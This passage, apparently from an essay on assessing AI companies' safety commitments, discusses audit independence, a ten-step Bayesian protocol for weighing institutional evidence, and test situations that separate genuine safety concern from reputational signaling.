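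For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technicians recheck 20% of their readings without notice. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at the others, so the rules caused the improvement. The experiment can't show which rule mattered most.

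AI auditing is still closer to the old system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, and proposes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest, which isn't yet feasible. How much a clean audit should raise an assessor's confidence therefore depends on who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could see.

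An assessor should also look at conduct that no one scores, such as how the company treats a safety team's request for chips in a busy month, or whether it corrects press errors that make it look good. Once an assessor publishes a list of such actions, companies will start to watch them too. Changing part of the list every year helps, although it makes scores harder to compare over time.

### A one-page protocol

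1. Name the institution, the risk and the period. Identify who controls the decisions that matter.
2. Write down at least three explanations, specific enough to predict different conduct. Define them so that only one can be true.
3. Choose starting probabilities from the record of similar institutions, plus a more trusting set and a more skeptical one.
4. Record each item as a source's claim. "The company says it lost $400 million" is evidence even if the figure is wrong.
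5. Trace every item to its origin, and merge those that depend on the same documents or people.
6. For each item, estimate its probability under every explanation. Check that the opposite conduct would have moved the result the other way.
7. For each sacrifice, estimate what the institution expected to lose and gain at the time.
8. If the institution knew that someone was keeping score, move the probabilities for that item closer together.
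9. Multiply, divide by the total, and repeat with the other starting probabilities and with different values for the most doubtful figures.
10. Ask someone who disagrees to fill in the same table. Report the range of results and the estimate on which the two of you differ most.

### What should change an assessor's mind

In the first version of the example, conditional concern is five times as likely as reputational signaling, so new evidence would reverse their order only if it were more than five times as probable under reputational signaling as under conditional concern. If the refusal was predictably popular, evidence 1.7 times as probable under reputational signaling would be enough.

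The assessor should decide in advance which observations would be that strong. These are good candidates, because each could turn out either way:

| Situation | Evidence of concern | Evidence of reputational signaling |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is about to take the lead and safety tests are unfinished | The company waits, and says little about it | It releases the model and argues that its rules did not apply |
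| Rivals offer a slowdown with inspections | It signs and admits the inspectors | It finds fault with every workable version |
| Inspectors arrive without notice | They find the precautions the company described | They find precautions that exist only on paper |
| A bill would force the company to change its practices | Its private letters to legislators support the bill | It praises the aim in public and asks for exemptions in private |
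| A court obtains a broad set of internal messages | Executives discuss the danger when they set release dates | Executives discuss it only as a matter of publicity |
| Safety staff object to a profitable release | The objection holds until they have fixed the problem | Executives overrule them, and the objectors lose influence |

A company whose concern is conditional might fail in the first situation and pass in the second, while an unconditionally concerned company should pass in both. The second situation is therefore better for testing whether a company is concerned at all, and the first for testing how much a concerned company will give up.
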